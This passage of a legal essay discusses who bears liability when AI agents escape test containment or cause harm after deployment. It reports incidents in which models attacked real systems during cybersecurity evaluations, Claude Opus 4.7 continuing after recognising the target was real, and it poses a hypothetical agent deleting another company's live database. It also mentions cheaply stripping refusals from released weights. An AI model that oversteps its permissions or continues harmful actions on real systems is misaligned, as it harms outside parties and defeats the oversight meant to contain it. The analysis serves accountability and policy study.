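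California courts generally don't reduce a victim's award because the victim was careless if the defendant caused the harm on purpose. Although OpenAI's AI agents behaved much like burglars, OpenAI would get the reduction because no person at the company intended the break-in.

In criminal law, a victim's weak security is no defence. Schneier on Security compares the July intrusion with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 through flaws in other people's software. A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, despite those flaws. The main difference is that Morris released his program deliberately, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

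### The tests at Irregular

In the July intrusion, OpenAI ran its own test, but other developers had outsourced theirs to Irregular, an Israeli company that builds practice networks for testing how well AI models can hack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

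In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, which shared its name with a real company's website. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

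Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs could reach the internet, so the rate among those that could may have been much higher.

| Decision in Anthropic's tests | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Running the models without the usual classifiers and monitoring | Anthropic |
| Telling the models that they had no internet access | Anthropic |
| Setting no limits on where they could look for the answer | Anthropic |
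| Choosing the fictional company's name | Irregular |
| Operating a test network that was open to the internet | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic |
| Checking the connections and reading the logs | Either company could have caught the problem, but neither did in time |

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for much of what happened, because Anthropic's own prompt gave the models false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it worked out the truth.

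The missing checks are harder to excuse. Anthropic started its review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by Friday, and it could have done a similar review in April or May. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepts responsibility for fixing the problems but leaves open how much Irregular is to blame.

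Meta and OpenAI disclosed their own cases in August; OpenAI's was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* reports that each company had supplied a model to Irregular, which ran the test environment. Both developers blamed a misconfiguration of that environment, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI attributed the mistake to Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case came from the same problem as Anthropic's. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why nobody stopped them before they did damage.

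In September, Google disclosed a case in which it had supplied the model and Irregular was again involved in the test. By then it was hard for any developer to assume a contractor's network was safe without checking it.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed its case was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is true of an open connection, but it is a poor defence because a routine check would have found the connection. OpenAI can at least say that its July agents got out through unknown flaws. Irregular later published a review, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that it contained nothing new and did not give the total number of incidents.

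### Can a developer delegate containment?

A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. It is still liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a bad contractor, giving unclear instructions or failing to check the contractor's work. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular could fall under the last two.

The law also treats some duties as impossible to delegate. In a 1968 California case, a driver's brakes failed three months after a mechanic had overhauled them, and she hit another car. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the state's Supreme Court held her liable because a car's owner is responsible for its brakes even after paying someone to fix them. The owner can try to recover the money from the mechanic.

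No court has yet decided whether AI containment is a duty of this kind, but there is a good case that it should be. The developer decides to test an unreleased model, knows the most about what it can do, and chooses which safeguards to remove. The people the model might harm do not choose the contractor and may be unable to collect damages from it. Irregular was worth a reported $450 million in September 2025, which would cover the damage from a small break-in but not from an attack that shut down hospitals.

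A developer that had to pay for its outside testers' mistakes would gain nothing by dropping them, because it would be liable for the same accidents if it tested in-house. It would also lose the benefits of outside testing, which Anthropic says include a wider range of tests and an independent view of its models. But if hiring a contractor removed the developer's liability, developers would have a reason to send their most dangerous tests to companies with little money to lose.

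A developer can therefore delegate containment, but it should remain answerable to outsiders if containment fails. It should at least test the contractor's network before handing over a model. In Anthropic's case, one attempt to open a public website from inside the test machines would probably have revealed the problem.

### When a customer sets the permissions

After release, customers make many of the decisions that a developer makes in its own tests. In *A Model Escapes. Your Business is on the Hook*, the nonprofit Fathom asks who is responsible when a business uses AI that it "didn't build and can't fully audit". The question is fair because a customer can choose an agent's settings sensibly only if the developer has explained what they do.

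| | Stays with the developer | Passes to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | How training makes the model react to obstacles | Which tasks to give it |
| Safeguards | The default settings, and which safeguards a customer can disable | Whether to disable them |
| Access | Which tools and permissions the product supports | Which accounts, keys and systems to connect |
| Information | Warnings about known risks | Acting on the warnings and training staff |

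In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes a way to divide liability between the two sides. A court would look at the specific step that did the harm and use the agent's logs to answer four questions:

- Had a person given the agent a goal?
- Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
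- Was it a high-risk step, such as one that nobody could undo or that affected an outsider, and did the agent take it without asking?

Yao applies this to the case of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and lets them choose their methods. Liability would then tend to fall on the company that let the agent make such commitments without asking the user.

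Suppose a freight company tells a coding agent to delete its old test databases. An engineer gives the agent an administrator key and turns off action review to save time. The key also gives access to a port operator's booking system, which the freight company uses for its shipments. The agent finds a database there with "test" in its name and deletes it. The database contains live bookings, and the port operator loses $400,000.

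The freight company had set a goal, and the deletion was an ordinary step towards it. The key let the agent delete another company's data, but nobody had authorised it to do so. The deletion was also irreversible and affected an outsider, so under Yao's standard the agent should have asked first.

The developer's share of the fault here depends partly on what the engineer saw when turning off action review. If the settings page mentioned only faster work and fewer interruptions, the developer should bear a large share. If it warned that the agent could permanently delete data on any system its keys gave it access to, and asked the engineer to confirm, most of the fault would shift to the freight company. Yao accepts that such an informed and specific choice can increase a user's share, but not that it excuses every serious act the agent then takes.

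The engineer's choice also can't bind the port operator, which never agreed to the risk. It affects only how the developer and the freight company divide the cost.

The port operator would still have to prove that turning off action review caused the loss. If tests showed that the reviewer blocked nine in ten deletions like this one, it probably did. If the reviewer blocked only three in ten, the deletion would probably have happened anyway. The port operator would then do better to focus on the administrator key, and the freight company could ask why the developer sold such a weak reviewer as a safeguard.

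Yao's comparison with an independent contractor understates the freight company's responsibility. A human contractor would pay for their own mistakes, but an agent cannot. Nor should a customer escape liability by giving vague instructions. Giving the agent an administrator key is itself a decision about means, because it determines how much damage the agent can do.

Logs matter a great deal when companies share control, because the developer and the customer may each hold part of the record. Yao would require the company that controls the logging to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and would let courts draw conclusions against it if those records were missing. He acknowledges that nobody has tested his framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of approving every request. Developers should expect users to stop reading the requests if a product asks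 for approval hundreds of times a day.

### Released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier, change a default or suspend a customer after something goes wrong. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy can then run and change the model on their own computers.

In July, Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. But an attacker can use an open-weight model just as freely, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

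Trained refusals are part of the published model, but further training can remove them. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

A developer may argue that a person who later removed a safeguard was an intervening cause of the harm. The argument is weak if the harm is an accident of the kind the safeguard existed to prevent, since developers know that some users will remove a model's refusals even if the licence forbids it. The argument is stronger if someone uses the altered model to commit a deliberate crime, because courts are more reluctant to hold a supplier liable for that.

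*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, while holding developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. The offence would put the blame for removing a safeguard on the person who removed it, but a victim may never find out who that was, while the developer is much easier to find.

A developer can also argue that withholding its weights would have changed nothing, because an equally capable model was already available. If that is true, it is a good defence, but the first developer to publish a model with a given dangerous ability cannot use it. That developer has to decide whether to publish based on how the model behaves without its refusals. It also has to allow for better tools that may make the model more dangerous later, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.
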